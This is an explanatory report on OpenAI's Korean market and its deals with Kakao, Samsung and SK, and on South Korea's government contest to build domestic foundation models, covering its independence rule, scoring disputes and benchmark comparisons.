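# OpenAI in South Korea and the debate over sovereign AI

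## OpenAI's Korean business and its deals with Kakao, Samsung and SK

South Korea is one of the most important markets for OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI also needs memory chips from two Korean manufacturers. The South Korean government is paying Korean companies to develop their own AI models, and there is debate over whether the country should rely on OpenAI's models or build its own.

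A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and used as the basis for many different products. A frontier model is one of the most capable in the world at a given time. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and whoever holds them can run the model. OpenAI keeps the weights of its frontier models and sells access through ChatGPT or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it, subject to its licence. Sovereign AI means AI that a country can build, run and change without another country's permission. Koreans disagree about how much of it they must make at home, but a service that a foreign company can withdraw does not meet that definition.

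### OpenAI Korea and its market

OpenAI opened its Seoul office in September 2025, its third in Asia after Tokyo and Singapore. At a first-anniversary press conference on September 9, 2026, the office's head, Kim Kyoung-hoon, said that ChatGPT had 35 percent more users in Korea than a year before, and that ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with extra security and management features for companies, had 28 times as many (안, 2026, *오픈AI코리아 총괄 "韓 기업용 챗GPT 이용자 1년 새 28배 늘어"*). Kim gave no starting number for Enterprise, so its current number of users can't be calculated from this figure. Some Korean firms had bought Enterprise from OpenAI's headquarters before the Seoul office opened.

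Outside firms' estimates of ChatGPT's Korean audience differ considerably. Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] ChatGPT tops 18 million users in Korea*, puts the app at 18.76 million monthly users in October 2026, up 43.8 percent in a year. That figure comes from the data service Mobile Index and, according to 최 (2026), in *한국인 1800만명 '챗GPT' 쓴다⋯사용시간은 2배↑*, excludes people who use ChatGPT only in a web browser. Average use per person rose from 110 minutes a month to 163. ZDNet Korea's *생성형 AI 앱 순위 공개* (2026) reports that a competing firm, WiseApp Retail, counted about 24.7 million users in September. Mobile Index counted about 18 million that month. Even the lower count is more than a third of the audience of KakaoTalk, the messaging app that nearly every Korean uses.

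OpenAI reports its paying customers as a worldwide total, which passed 100 million by early December 2026, according to Edaily's *챗GPT 유료 이용자 1억명 돌파…AI 에이전트 ‘닷츠’ 대중화 시동* (2026). A better hint of Korea's commercial importance is its rank in users of Dots, OpenAI's personal agent, which keeps working on tasks while its user is away. In October, Kim told developers in Seoul that Korea had the third-highest number of weekly Dots users of any country (김, 2026, *김경훈 오픈AI코리아 대표 "한국, AI 에이전트 '닷츠' 이용자 세계 3위"*). OpenAI extended Dots to its 20-dollar-a-month plan only in December, so the October ranking probably reflects people on more expensive plans.

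No Korean assistant comes near these numbers in the Mobile Index data. Anthropic's Claude, another American product, is second with about 2.1 million app users. A. (pronounced "A-dot"), the assistant of the phone company SK Telecom, lost 42.5 percent of its users in a year and had about 1.07 million left. Naver, Korea's leading search company, has held up better. About 91 percent of ChatGPT app users also used Naver's app in October, according to 정 (2026), in *[IT돋보기] "韓 챗GPT 이용자 10명 중 9명은 네이버도 함께 이용"*, where an industry source attributes Naver's continued use to its strength in current information, shopping and user reviews. But the share of Naver users who also open ChatGPT rose from 28.3 percent at the start of the year to 36.4 percent in October, and the overlap figures don't measure how many questions people now ask ChatGPT instead of Naver.

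### Kakao: a channel to nearly every Korean

OpenAI formed its first big Korean partnership before it had a Seoul office. On February 4, 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed an agreement with Kakao, which owns KakaoTalk, an online bank and the country's largest taxi-hailing app. Fortune's *OpenAI partners with one of South Korea’s tech giants* (2025) reports that Kakao could use ChatGPT in its new AI services, while OpenAI gained an ally when DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of cheap and capable models, had unsettled American AI companies. The article mentions no price, minimum purchase or exclusivity, so it is hard to judge from outside how far the agreement binds either side.

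The Kakao deal has produced a working service, ChatGPT for Kakao, which runs inside KakaoTalk. The data-centre agreements have not yet produced one. In June 2026, Kakao added a ChatGPT chatbot that people can summon during a one-to-one or group conversation by typing an @ sign, to ask a question or request an image (백, 2026, *카카오, 카톡 채팅방서 바로 묻고 답하는 ‘챗GPT 챗봇’ 출시*). A month later, it brought ChatGPT for Kakao to the desktop version of KakaoTalk (박, 2026, *PC 카카오톡에서도 '챗GPT 포 카톡' 된다*).

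Kakao's chief executive, Chung Shin-a, told investors in August that about 13 million people had signed up for ChatGPT for Kakao by the end of the second quarter. 정 (2026), in *[컨콜] 카카오 "카카오톡에서 쓰는 챗GPT 누적 가입자 1300만명"* also quotes Chung as saying that users sent more than six messages a day on average and stayed for about eight minutes. The 13 million is a cumulative total that includes people who tried the service once. Kakao's target was 10 million monthly active users across all its AI services by the end of 2026, and in November it still expected to reach that. If the target includes ChatGPT for Kakao, several million of those who signed up are not regular users.

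By then the company was talking mostly about its own assistant. Kakao develops models under the name Kanana, and in December it planned to begin a pilot of Kanana Space, an assistant that opens anywhere in KakaoTalk with a two-finger swipe. 박 (2026), in *카카오, AI 전략 새판…2028년 손익분기점 달성 목표*, reports that it takes spoken or typed requests to send messages, manage a calendar, search the web, and carry out tasks such as buying a gift or transferring money. ChatGPT for Kakao does not appear in the long account of the November investor call by 정 (2026), in *[컨콜 종합] 카카오 "더 속도감 있게 AI 서비스 확대"*. The omission shows where Kakao wants investors to look for growth, though it doesn't prove that the partnership is cooling.

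The independence costs money. Kakao's AI services lost about 64 billion won in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the second, according to 정 (2026), in *카카오, 3분기 매출 2조867억·영업익 2403억원⋯카톡 광고·커머스 성장 [종합]*. Spending on outside services and infrastructure rose by 8 percent, partly because of the cost of training and running models. Kakao expects its AI business to break even in 2028. Chung conceded on the November call that the services had spread more slowly than the capital markets had hoped, and called this a painful verdict.

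The main commercial question in the deal is whether Kakao or OpenAI ends up with the customer relationship. Chung argues that Kakao does. AI agents from the big foreign companies start by asking for access to a person's email, calendar and messages, so they depend on other companies' platforms, whereas KakaoTalk already holds the conversations and relationships of about 50 million people. This argument is fair as long as Kakao decides what an outside assistant may read. That issue was due for discussion in June 2026, when Altman planned to visit Kakao's headquarters. Industry sources expected talks on linking ChatGPT and KakaoTalk more closely, particularly on using the context of conversations across the two, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI's Sam Altman to visit Korea for talks with major tech firms* (2026).

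박 (2026), in *샘 올트먼 오픈AI CEO, 삼성·SK 회동…AI·반도체 협력 강화*, reports that Altman's June visit to Seoul was postponed and that his trip at the end of October was his first there in a year. The June programme had included Samsung, Kakao and Naver. The reported meetings in October were with Samsung and SK.

### Samsung, SK and the science ministry

Samsung and SK signed agreements with OpenAI on October 1, 2025, after Altman, Samsung chairman Lee Jae-yong and SK chairman Chey Tae-won met President Lee Jae-myung at the presidential office. The agreements brought both groups into Stargate, OpenAI's programme for building AI infrastructure around the world. They cover chips that Korea would export and data centres that OpenAI and its partners would build in Korea. The data centre plans have become known as Stargate Korea.

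OpenAI (2025) announced that Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, SK's chipmaker, planned to raise production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". DRAM is the standard working memory of computers. A wafer start is one silicon disc entering production, and each disc yields many chips. Jie (2026), in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*, points out that the figure is a production target based on OpenAI's projected demand, not a binding order. The figure is often repeated as if it were a purchase. The two manufacturers signed letters of intent to supply memory, which are promises to keep negotiating.

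The commitments on data centres are even looser. According to OpenAI's announcement, SK Telecom and OpenAI would "explore" building a centre, and three Samsung companies would "assess" further capacity. The Ministry of Science and ICT signed a memorandum of understanding to evaluate sites outside the Seoul metropolitan area. Such a memorandum normally binds neither side to buy or build anything. The ministry wanted data centres in the provinces to spread growth and jobs beyond the capital.

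김 (2026), in *알트먼 CEO, 삼성·SK 회동…스타게이트 협력 강화 '기대'*, describes how the companies have since divided the work. In the southwest, SK Telecom is to build a centre with OpenAI and use it to develop AI services and new data-centre technology. The leading candidate site is a development district in Jangseong, next to the city of Gwangju. In the southeast, Samsung and OpenAI are planning a centre around the port city of Pohang. Samsung SDS, the group's IT services company, signed a letter of intent to develop and run data centres with OpenAI. The builder Samsung C&T and the shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries agreed to work on data centres that float at sea.

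OpenAI and Samsung's deal has so far mostly delivered OpenAI's software to Samsung, although the signatories presented it as a deal about Korean chips and Korean data centres. The 2025 announcement mentioned only briefly that Samsung and SK would look at using ChatGPT in their own operations. By July 2026 Samsung Electronics had confirmed that it would give ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to all its employees, as Han (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reported from a summit in San Francisco where Altman met President Lee again. Kim Kyoung-hoon calls it one of the largest deployments of ChatGPT anywhere, and it has made Samsung one of OpenAI's biggest corporate customers. Samsung staff use it in research, marketing, overseas sales and production management. Samsung SDS is also the Korean pilot partner for Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme.

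### Stargate Korea after a year

Asked about Stargate Korea at the September 2026 press conference, Kim said it was taking longer than expected. 안 (2026), in *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려" [일문일답]*, reports Kim's explanation that OpenAI's technology had moved so fast that the data centre the partners imagined in October 2025 was no longer quite the one they needed, and they were still adjusting the plans. Kim added that several companies in each group were involved, including a new one called SK Hyper, and hoped to have good news soon.

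The explanation is plausible, since the equipment inside an AI data centre changes with every generation of chips, but it does not easily account for the progress other companies made in the same period. Amazon's cloud division and SK, one of OpenAI's own partners, are already building a large AI data centre in Ulsan, and Microsoft is pursuing another in Busan, according to 김 (2026), in *한국이 AI 데이터센터 명당?*. 김 lists OpenAI as still in talks, and warns that projects of this size need a great deal of electricity and many permits, so the start of construction will be the main sign of progress. Samsung has meanwhile gone ahead without OpenAI. On November 2, 2026, Samsung SDS announced that it had started building a 60-megawatt data centre in Gumi. It is investing 427.3 billion won and expects to finish the centre at the end of 2028. The Pohang project with OpenAI is separate and has neither a published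 budget nor a date for breaking ground, according to 장 (2026), in *[유미's 픽] "이재용이 콕 찍은 구미"…삼성 60조 투자 시동, 다음은 오픈AI?*.

So neither Korean law nor a shortage of willing partners can be the whole reason, and money may be part of it. Jie says Altman arrived in Korea needing to secure enough memory and raise billions for the infrastructure around it, at a time when investors want clearer returns on AI spending. Kim did not mention financing in September.

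Altman landed on the evening of Friday, October 30 and spent Saturday with Samsung and SK. He spoke to about 50 Samsung executives in Yongin, south of Seoul, at a session on using AI to run a company. Chey hosted him for lunch with the management of SK hynix and SK Telecom. OpenAI's vice-president for hardware, Richard Ho, was in the delegation, which suggests that chips were on the agenda, but nobody published what the lunch covered. The visit produced no investment figure or construction date. Writing about the trip more than a year after the signing, 김 says the remaining test is whether the memory talks and data-centre plans become contracts.

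### Who depends on whom

Kim Jang-hyun, a professor of data science at Sungkyunkwan University in Seoul, expressed doubt about Korea's role in OpenAI's plans on the day of the Kakao signing. Kim told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Fortune, that Koreans were loyal, frequent and technically skilled users, so OpenAI might use the country as "a testing ground before expanding globally".

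OpenAI's own account of its Korean business partly supports this, though Kim Kyoung-hoon, the head of OpenAI Korea, presents it as a compliment. Kim said in September that Korean feedback goes to headquarters with every new model, and that it helped with the image and voice models and with GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI was then promoting. OpenAI has also shown advertisements in ChatGPT to some Korean users since June 2026, which Kim said people could regard as a test for now. When a reporter asked how the company balanced advertising against privacy, OpenAI's answer was that it studies when an advertisement is appropriate and that many of its staff are wary of the business. The answer did not address what personal data the advertisements use.

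OpenAI has a more concrete offer on data for companies. It stores the data of its Enterprise, education and API customers in Korea, but when a model answers a request, some of that data still goes to the server doing the computing, wherever that is. OpenAI is preparing to do this processing in Korea too, and Kim Kyoung-hoon said it was in talks with several Korean infrastructure companies. The list of covered customers did not include ordinary ChatGPT accounts. Kim also hopes that OpenAI's models will one day run on a Korean company's cloud, and said it was by chance that its present cloud partners are mostly American. Either step would address a worry about where Korean data goes, but neither, as described, would let Koreans change the model or keep it running against OpenAI's wishes, as sovereign AI requires.

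On the larger charge of dependence, OpenAI accepts that Korea should have its own models. Asked about the state's investment in them, Kim Kyoung-hoon said that domestic models were necessary, that users need a choice of models at different prices, and that the spending would train people and build up suppliers, which would help OpenAI in the long run. It is easy for OpenAI to take this position while its app has many times the users of any Korean assistant, and the position may change as the contest among Korean developers progresses.

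Korea's strongest bargaining advantage, its production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), predates all of these agreements. AI processors need HBM, which consists of stacked DRAM chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and demand far exceeds supply. Samsung announced in late October 2026 that it had sold all its HBM for 2027. SK hynix said that firm contracts and continuing negotiations together accounted for its production through 2029, and its head of HBM sales, Kim Ki-tae, told investors that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. The research firm TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise by 121 percent in 2027, partly because of the shift to a newer and more expensive generation. OpenAI has a more pressing need for a secure supply of memory because it is designing its own AI processors with the American chip company Broadcom. An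 industry source told Jie that buyers lose flexibility in a shortage, so long relationships with the two Korean manufacturers matter more.

In October 2025 the 900,000 wafers looked like a favour to Korea, because OpenAI would be a huge new customer for its factories. A year later the factories have more customers than they can serve, and the lack of a binding order is at least as much OpenAI's problem as theirs. But the bargaining power belongs to Samsung and SK hynix, which will use it to get better prices and longer contracts. It doesn't directly help Kakao, which competes with OpenAI for the attention of the same users, or a ministry that wants a data centre in Jangseong. The two kinds of dependence also differ in timing. OpenAI needs memory that manufacturers allocate years ahead, while a Korean company that has built its work around ChatGPT needs the service every day.

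## How the national model project chooses and tests Korean models

South Korea's main attempt to depend less on foreign AI is a contest among Korean companies developing their own foundation models. The Ministry of Science and ICT, or science ministry, has supported the competing companies since June 2025 and eliminates teams at successive evaluations until two remain. OpenAI's partners SK Telecom and Kakao both entered. SK Telecom is still competing, but the ministry eliminated Kakao before testing any models.

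### Aims, money and the people in charge

The plan for the national model project predates President Lee Jae-myung's government. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Sovereign AI Gambit* dates the announcement to January 2025, under an acting president. Officials designed the project over the following months under the working title "World Best LLM" (large language model). It launched in June, after Lee took office. Lee appointed Ha Jung-woo, then head of AI at Naver, as the first presidential chief AI adviser. Days later, Lee nominated Bae Kyung-hoon, who had led model development at LG, as science minister.

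Ha and Bae had run the two largest language model projects in the country, and startup founders worried that public money would flow to their former employers, Naver and LG. In the first evaluation, in January 2026, LG's team ranked highest and the ministry eliminated Naver's.

The target was at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The competing companies helped choose the models used for comparison. Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung said in January 2026 that each company had set its own target models and that some, including LG, had matched or beaten theirs, while a gap to the very best models remained (briefing transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project*, 2026). By October Bae was describing a more modest aim, bringing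 the Korean models closer to the open-weight models in use around the world, according to Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

The government budgeted 200 billion won, about 150 million dollars, for the project in 2025. Teams receive data and help with recruiting, but the most valuable support is probably the use of GPUs, the processors used to train AI models. For the second half of 2026 the ministry promised about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, up from around 768 in the first half. An official put the cost of renting them for six months at about 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion won for three teams, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. The 1,000 is probably each team's allocation, because if three teams shared it, the rent would come to 120 million won per chip for half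 a year.

### From fifteen applicants to five teams

Fifteen consortia applied by the July 21, 2025 deadline, each including university or graduate students, as the government required. The Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development* lists their leaders and the planned cuts: to ten teams after a document review, to five in early August, and eventually to two. Kakao and the phone company KT were among the 15 applicants but not among the five teams that remained after the second cut.

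The five teams came from LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, the startup Upstage, and NC AI, which belongs to the game company NCSoft. The ministry first planned to name the two winners in 2027, then moved the decision up to the end of 2026, and now expects to make it in February 2027.

### What counts as training from scratch

The ministry judges whether a model is Korean by how it was trained. A model's weights normally start as random numbers. During training, software repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real data and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A developer can skip most of that work by fine-tuning, which means starting with weights that somebody else has trained and adjusting them a little. According to KoreaTechDesk, the ministry accepts a model as trained from scratch only if its weights started out random and the team can document the whole of the training.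 Teams may borrow the design of a published model, but they may not reuse another developer's trained weights. Ryu said the ministry encourages teams to use open-source work, as long as they do the training themselves.

The rule was first tested around New Year 2026, when Ko Suk-hyun, the chief executive of Sionic AI, which had been one of the 15 applicants, published an analysis suggesting that Upstage's model, Solar Open 100B, was a fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko had compared the two models' LayerNorm parameters, a small group of weights that rescale the signals passing through each layer, and found a cosine similarity of 96.8 percent. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two lists of numbers treated as directions in space, and lists that point in exactly the same direction score 100 percent.

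The figure is weak evidence of copying. LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so even unrelated models tend to have a high cosine similarity. For example, if two unrelated lists of weights vary around the same average with a standard deviation of 18 percent of that average, their cosine similarity will be about 1 ÷ (1 + 0.18²), or 97 percent, which is close to what Ko found. Upstage responded using the Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average before comparing them and so removes the similarity that any two models would share. On that measure, the company found no common pattern. Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, agreed that cosine similarity alone could not establish plagiarism.

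Upstage's better evidence was the training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) that its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed at a public session in Seoul on January 2. The model's error began high and fell gradually, while its scores on a standard knowledge test rose. A model that started from Zhipu's trained weights would have had a low error almost from the beginning. The logs were Upstage's own, so the ministry checked the model again before the evaluation. On January 15, Ryu announced that every team except Naver Cloud had met the rule. Expert reviewers criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom had credited other people's work, but they treated this as an ethical lapse, not grounds for failing either team.

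Naver Cloud's case was harder because nobody disputed the facts. Its model handled sound and video as well as text, so it needed encoders, which turn recordings and pictures into numbers the language model can process. Naver stated in its technical report that the video and audio encoders used the weights of an existing open model. Ryu said that building on outside encoders was common practice. The fault was that Naver had left the weights frozen, using them exactly as another developer had trained them, and the ministry concluded that Naver had not trained this part of its model at all.

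Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones made up only a small share of the model. It gave this explanation after the evaluation had closed, and the ministry did not take it into account. Ryu added that Naver had never asked beforehand whether borrowed encoders were allowed.

Relying on a foreign encoder is a milder dependence than relying on ChatGPT, because Naver held its own copy of the weights and the foreign developer could not withdraw them. But Naver had not shown that it could make an encoder itself. The ministry's rule therefore protects the ability to build AI more than the ability to keep it running, though a country could reasonably care more about keeping it running. The rule also left a gap, because a team that trained foreign encoder weights further would avoid Ryu's objection to frozen weights while still having started from someone else's training.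 Ryu promised more specific standards, with scores that depend on how much of the training a team has done itself.

NC AI was eliminated in the same evaluation for a different reason, probably its score. Ryu said all the other teams, a group that includes NC AI, had met the independence rule. The ministry did not publish NC AI's score.

### An extra place for Motif

The ministry had planned for one team to go, but two did, so it opened a new call to fill the vacancy. Any company that could assemble a consortium could apply, including those the ministry had already rejected, and it promised the newcomer the same GPUs and total time as the other teams. Motif Technologies, a startup whose 2025 application had been unsuccessful, won the place in February 2026.

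Critics objected that the ministry had changed its rules halfway through. Parliament's annual audit in October revealed that five of the eight judges who chose the extra team had judged earlier rounds. Three of the five had sat on the panel for the evaluation that removed Naver Cloud and NC AI, according to 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*. The agency that manages the panels had more than 7,500 people on its register and had not used 57 percent of them in five years, though the overlap does not show bias and experienced judges may be useful. The agency's head agreed to look at the problem again.

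### The second evaluation

On August 18, 2026, the ministry announced that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage would go on to the third stage and that Motif was out. The scoring had three parts:

- **Benchmarks, 40 points.** Of these, 25 came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of tests run by a private company in San Francisco. The other 15 came from tests by Korea's National Information Society Agency (NIA), which cover Korean, mathematics, safety and four other fields.
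- **Experts, 35 points.** Ten outside specialists, half of them academics, judged each team's technology, its results and plans, and its likely contribution to the wider economy.
- **Users, 25 points.** The heads of 49 AI startups gave up to 15 points, and 185 members of the public gave up to 10. The ministry had drawn the public panel at random, with quotas for age and sex.

The ministry first published only averages, gaps and the best score on each item, which are listed in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026). Nine days later, it released every team's total. The table compares Motif with LG AI Research, the lowest-ranked team to survive. LG's benchmark score is its total minus its other scores.

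| Part | Maximum | Average of four teams | Gap, first to fourth | Motif | LG AI Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 | 24.6 | 20.6 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 | 27.1 | 29.5 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 | 14.1 | 18.9 |
| Total | 100 | 68.8 | 4.8 | 65.8 | 69.0 |

Users had the fewest points to award, but their scores spread the teams furthest apart. The gap between the top and bottom teams was 5.0 points among users and 4.0 on benchmarks, so a team with the largest benchmark lead over a rival could still lose to it unless the experts' scores made up the difference. Motif led LG by 4.0 points on benchmarks but trailed by 4.8 among users and by 2.4 among experts, which left it 3.2 points behind overall.

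SK Telecom came first with 70.6 points and Upstage second with 69.9, according to *과기부, 독파모 2차 평가 점수 공개···SKT 70.6점 1위* (선, 2026). With the user scores subtracted, Upstage would have led with 51.8 points out of 75, followed by Motif with 51.7, SK Telecom with 51.5 and LG with 50.1, and LG would have been eliminated.

Ryu had told reporters that no single part decided the result and that the public's votes had not affected who went through. The second claim is correct, because Motif is still last without the public's 10 points. Motif is also last, by 0.3 points, without the startup heads' 15. The first claim is harder to defend, because the two groups of users together did decide the result.

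### Motif's objection

Motif at first accepted the result but filed a formal objection nine days later, though it had already ruled out taking part in the third stage, according to 유 (2026), in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*. The company asked for the detailed scores and the experts' reasons, and asked whether the users had tested the models without knowing who made them. It also complained that its model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index against LG's 31, but the ministry's formula had reduced that 16-point lead to about four points, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*.

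The ministry replied that it had agreed on the scoring weights with the contestants and announced them in advance. It said it had given practical use more weight because the project is meant to produce models that people will use. It promised to decide on the objection within 15 days, but said it would mainly review whether the procedure was proper. It published the scores that evening with the other teams' consent, and Motif remained out of the contest.

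The ministry has the better case on the arithmetic. The published figures fit a simple conversion, with each point on the 100-point index worth a quarter of a point in the contest, so a lead of 16 becomes a lead of four. Motif's real disagreement is with the index's weight of 25 points. 이 (2026), in *[시론] 모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, defends that weight. 이, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, points out that the index tests models only in English and that Motif came last on the NIA's tests. If the national model had been chosen on the index alone, every team would have spent public money on climbing an American company's ranking.

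Teams already had some reason to try to raise their benchmark scores. AfterQuery, an American data company, approached contestants around July 2026 with data and methods that it said could raise particular scores, according to 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*. 이 writes that Motif had bought a dataset related to the index. Motif denied any special training to raise its score, and nobody has established wrongdoing. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check the models, and the firm found no sign of systematic memorisation. But the firm sees only a model's answers, so it can't determine what went into the training.

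Motif has a stronger case on the human judges. 이 concedes that written opinions from ten people are a weak basis for 35 points and that nobody could reproduce them. The user test had a plainer flaw, because the testers knew which company had made each model. Motif, a small firm competing with two of the country's biggest corporate groups, finished 4.8 points behind LG among users. Brand recognition can hardly explain that whole gap, since Upstage is also a startup and scored 18.1, less than a point behind LG. But Motif lost by 3.2 points overall, and nobody can tell from these scores how much of the gap among users came from its name.

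### What is known about the third evaluation

Bae, the minister in charge, has also criticised the project's evaluation system. In August 2026 Bae said it was "lagging behind global standards", and on the day Motif's objection became public, Bae asked whether a system designed a year and a half earlier still made sense when AI changes every three to six months. By September there were reports that the ministry might cancel the last evaluation as it prepared a separate and much larger frontier AI programme. Bae promised the evaluation would go ahead.

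The three remaining teams have until the end of January 2027 to improve their models, and the ministry plans to finish the evaluation in mid-February. In early November it had not settled the criteria, according to 김 (2026), in *[단독] 독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*. The most likely change is a blind user test that hides the names of companies and models. The ministry had doubted that this would work, because testers can often identify a model by asking it questions. Some contestants replied that hiding the names is still better than showing them, even if some testers might guess, and an industry source told 김 that the discussions were moving toward a blind test.

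The split of 40, 35 and 25 points may change too. Contestants want benchmarks to count for less, although all three survivors scored below Motif on that part and so have an obvious interest in arguing for this. The ministry also wants a "moving target", its term for criteria that it adjusts with the teams as the technology develops. Kim Kyung-man, who heads its AI policy office, said that the field had turned sharply towards agents, difficult reasoning and coding during the second evaluation (서, 2026, *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*).

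Changing the target keeps the test relevant but makes the result easier to dispute. Kim Jang-hyun, the Sungkyunkwan University professor who doubted Korea's role in OpenAI's plans, argues that if usability is to count again, the ministry should give the teams specific targets in advance so that the loser can accept the outcome. Others quoted in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) would replace general impressions with measurements such as response time, running cost and how reliably a model works with other software. The ministry could publish these measurements in full, and outsiders could repeat them. But teams need time to prepare for them, and in early November the models were due in less than three months.

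## What the Korean developers argue and how their models compare

The companies developing Korean models agree that the country needs some models of its own. They give different reasons, which tend to fit their businesses, and several also work closely with foreign AI companies.

### The developers' positions

LG AI Research argues for large models. For the second evaluation it enlarged its K-EXAONE model from 236 billion parameters (weights) to 750 billion. Lim Woo-hyung, the laboratory's co-head, said that small models alone would not close the gap with the big foreign companies, and that LG wanted to equal or beat them at the same scale, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*. Lim admitted that the gain since the first evaluation might look modest. The results in LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B* are mixed. The larger model fixes far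 more of the software faults in a standard coding test than the smaller one (68.2 percent against 49.4), but scores slightly lower on a test of general knowledge (83.5 against 83.8). LG wants K-EXAONE to become a frontier-level model for specialists, and its first customers could be the group's own electronics, chemical and battery companies.

SK Telecom describes its 688-billion-parameter model, A.X K2, as part of a national effort to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary systems" (*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026)). Its parent group, SK, is planning a data centre with OpenAI. In July 2026 SK also expanded partnerships with Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, and signed a letter of intent with the chip company Nvidia worth more than 500 billion dollars (Nam, *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms* (2026)). The two policies are compatible, since SK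 can rent computing capacity to American companies and also run its own model. But they also mean that SK can profit from AI even if few people use A.X K2.

The startup Upstage calls frontier models "a matter of national capability" in its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). For the last stage of the contest, it plans to offer Solar through the web portal Daum and add other Asian languages so that it can sell abroad. It is also working with FuriosaAI, a Korean designer of AI chips, according to Lee (2026) in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. Part of Solar's appeal is that it splits Korean text into fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, which reduces the computing needed. The foreign models that Upstage examined need 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens for the same Korean text.

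Naver's case for its HyperCLOVA X models rests on Korean language and culture, and on its control of the whole system, from the data centre to the search engine. The encoders that led to its elimination weakened its claim to control. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that they came from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Naver has since focused on infrastructure. It plans to build one gigawatt of data-centre capacity by 2029, with a site in the city of Sejong, and has agreed to install 200 megawatts of Nvidia's newest systems. Naver also had a business interest in the contest while it was competing, because the government rented processors from Naver and SK Telecom for the other three teams in the first round.

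Kakao relies on OpenAI for ChatGPT inside KakaoTalk and on its own Kanana models for the assistant it is building. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) reports results on a test based on Korea's college entrance exam. The 30-billion-parameter reasoning version of Kanana-2 scored 45.4, while a Qwen model of the same size scored 74.0 and an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters scored 67.8. These are small models, and Kakao may value low running costs more than exam results. Still, Kanana's score gives little reason to think Kakao could soon handle difficult questions without a partner.

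Motif, which the ministry eliminated in August, has the strongest Korean model on the main international index. Kan and colleagues say it has fewer than 30 staff and has raised $17 million. They estimate that all the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, would cost about $15 million at current prices.

### How the models score

The table uses version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which the ministry also used in the contest. The Korean scores, published on August 13, 2026, are from Kim's *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points* (2026). The Chinese score is from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs K-EXAONE*, and the American score, for an Anthropic model, is from Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (August 26, 2026). The sizes of the Korean models come from their developers' documents, including *Motif 3* (2026). "Active" parameters are those a model uses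 for any one token, and a model with fewer of them is cheaper to run.

| Model | Parameters in billions (active) | Technical report | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | 314 (13) | August 2026 | Open | 47 |
| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | 250 (15) | July 2026 | Open | 37 |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | 688 (33) | August 2026 | Open | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG) | 750 (37) | August 2026 | Open, Apache 2.0 licence | 31 |
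| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | – | – | Open, with commercial limits | 60 |
| Leading American model (Anthropic) | – | – | Closed | 63 |

If the ministry applied its original target of 95 percent to this index, a Korean model would need about 60 points. Kimi K3 reaches that score, but no Korean model comes close. Upstage narrowed the gap slightly within two weeks, when its newer Solar Pro 4 scored 42 (Kim, 2026, *AAII*). Artificial Analysis then called South Korea a solid third in AI behind the United States and China. That judgement reflects how many competent developers the country has, but it remains far behind the other two.

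The two smallest Korean models, Motif's and Upstage's, have the two highest scores so far, with less than half as many parameters as LG's. This counts against LG's argument but doesn't refute it, because LG's own score rose from 22 to 31 on the same version of the index when it enlarged its model, and a large model may have more room to improve.

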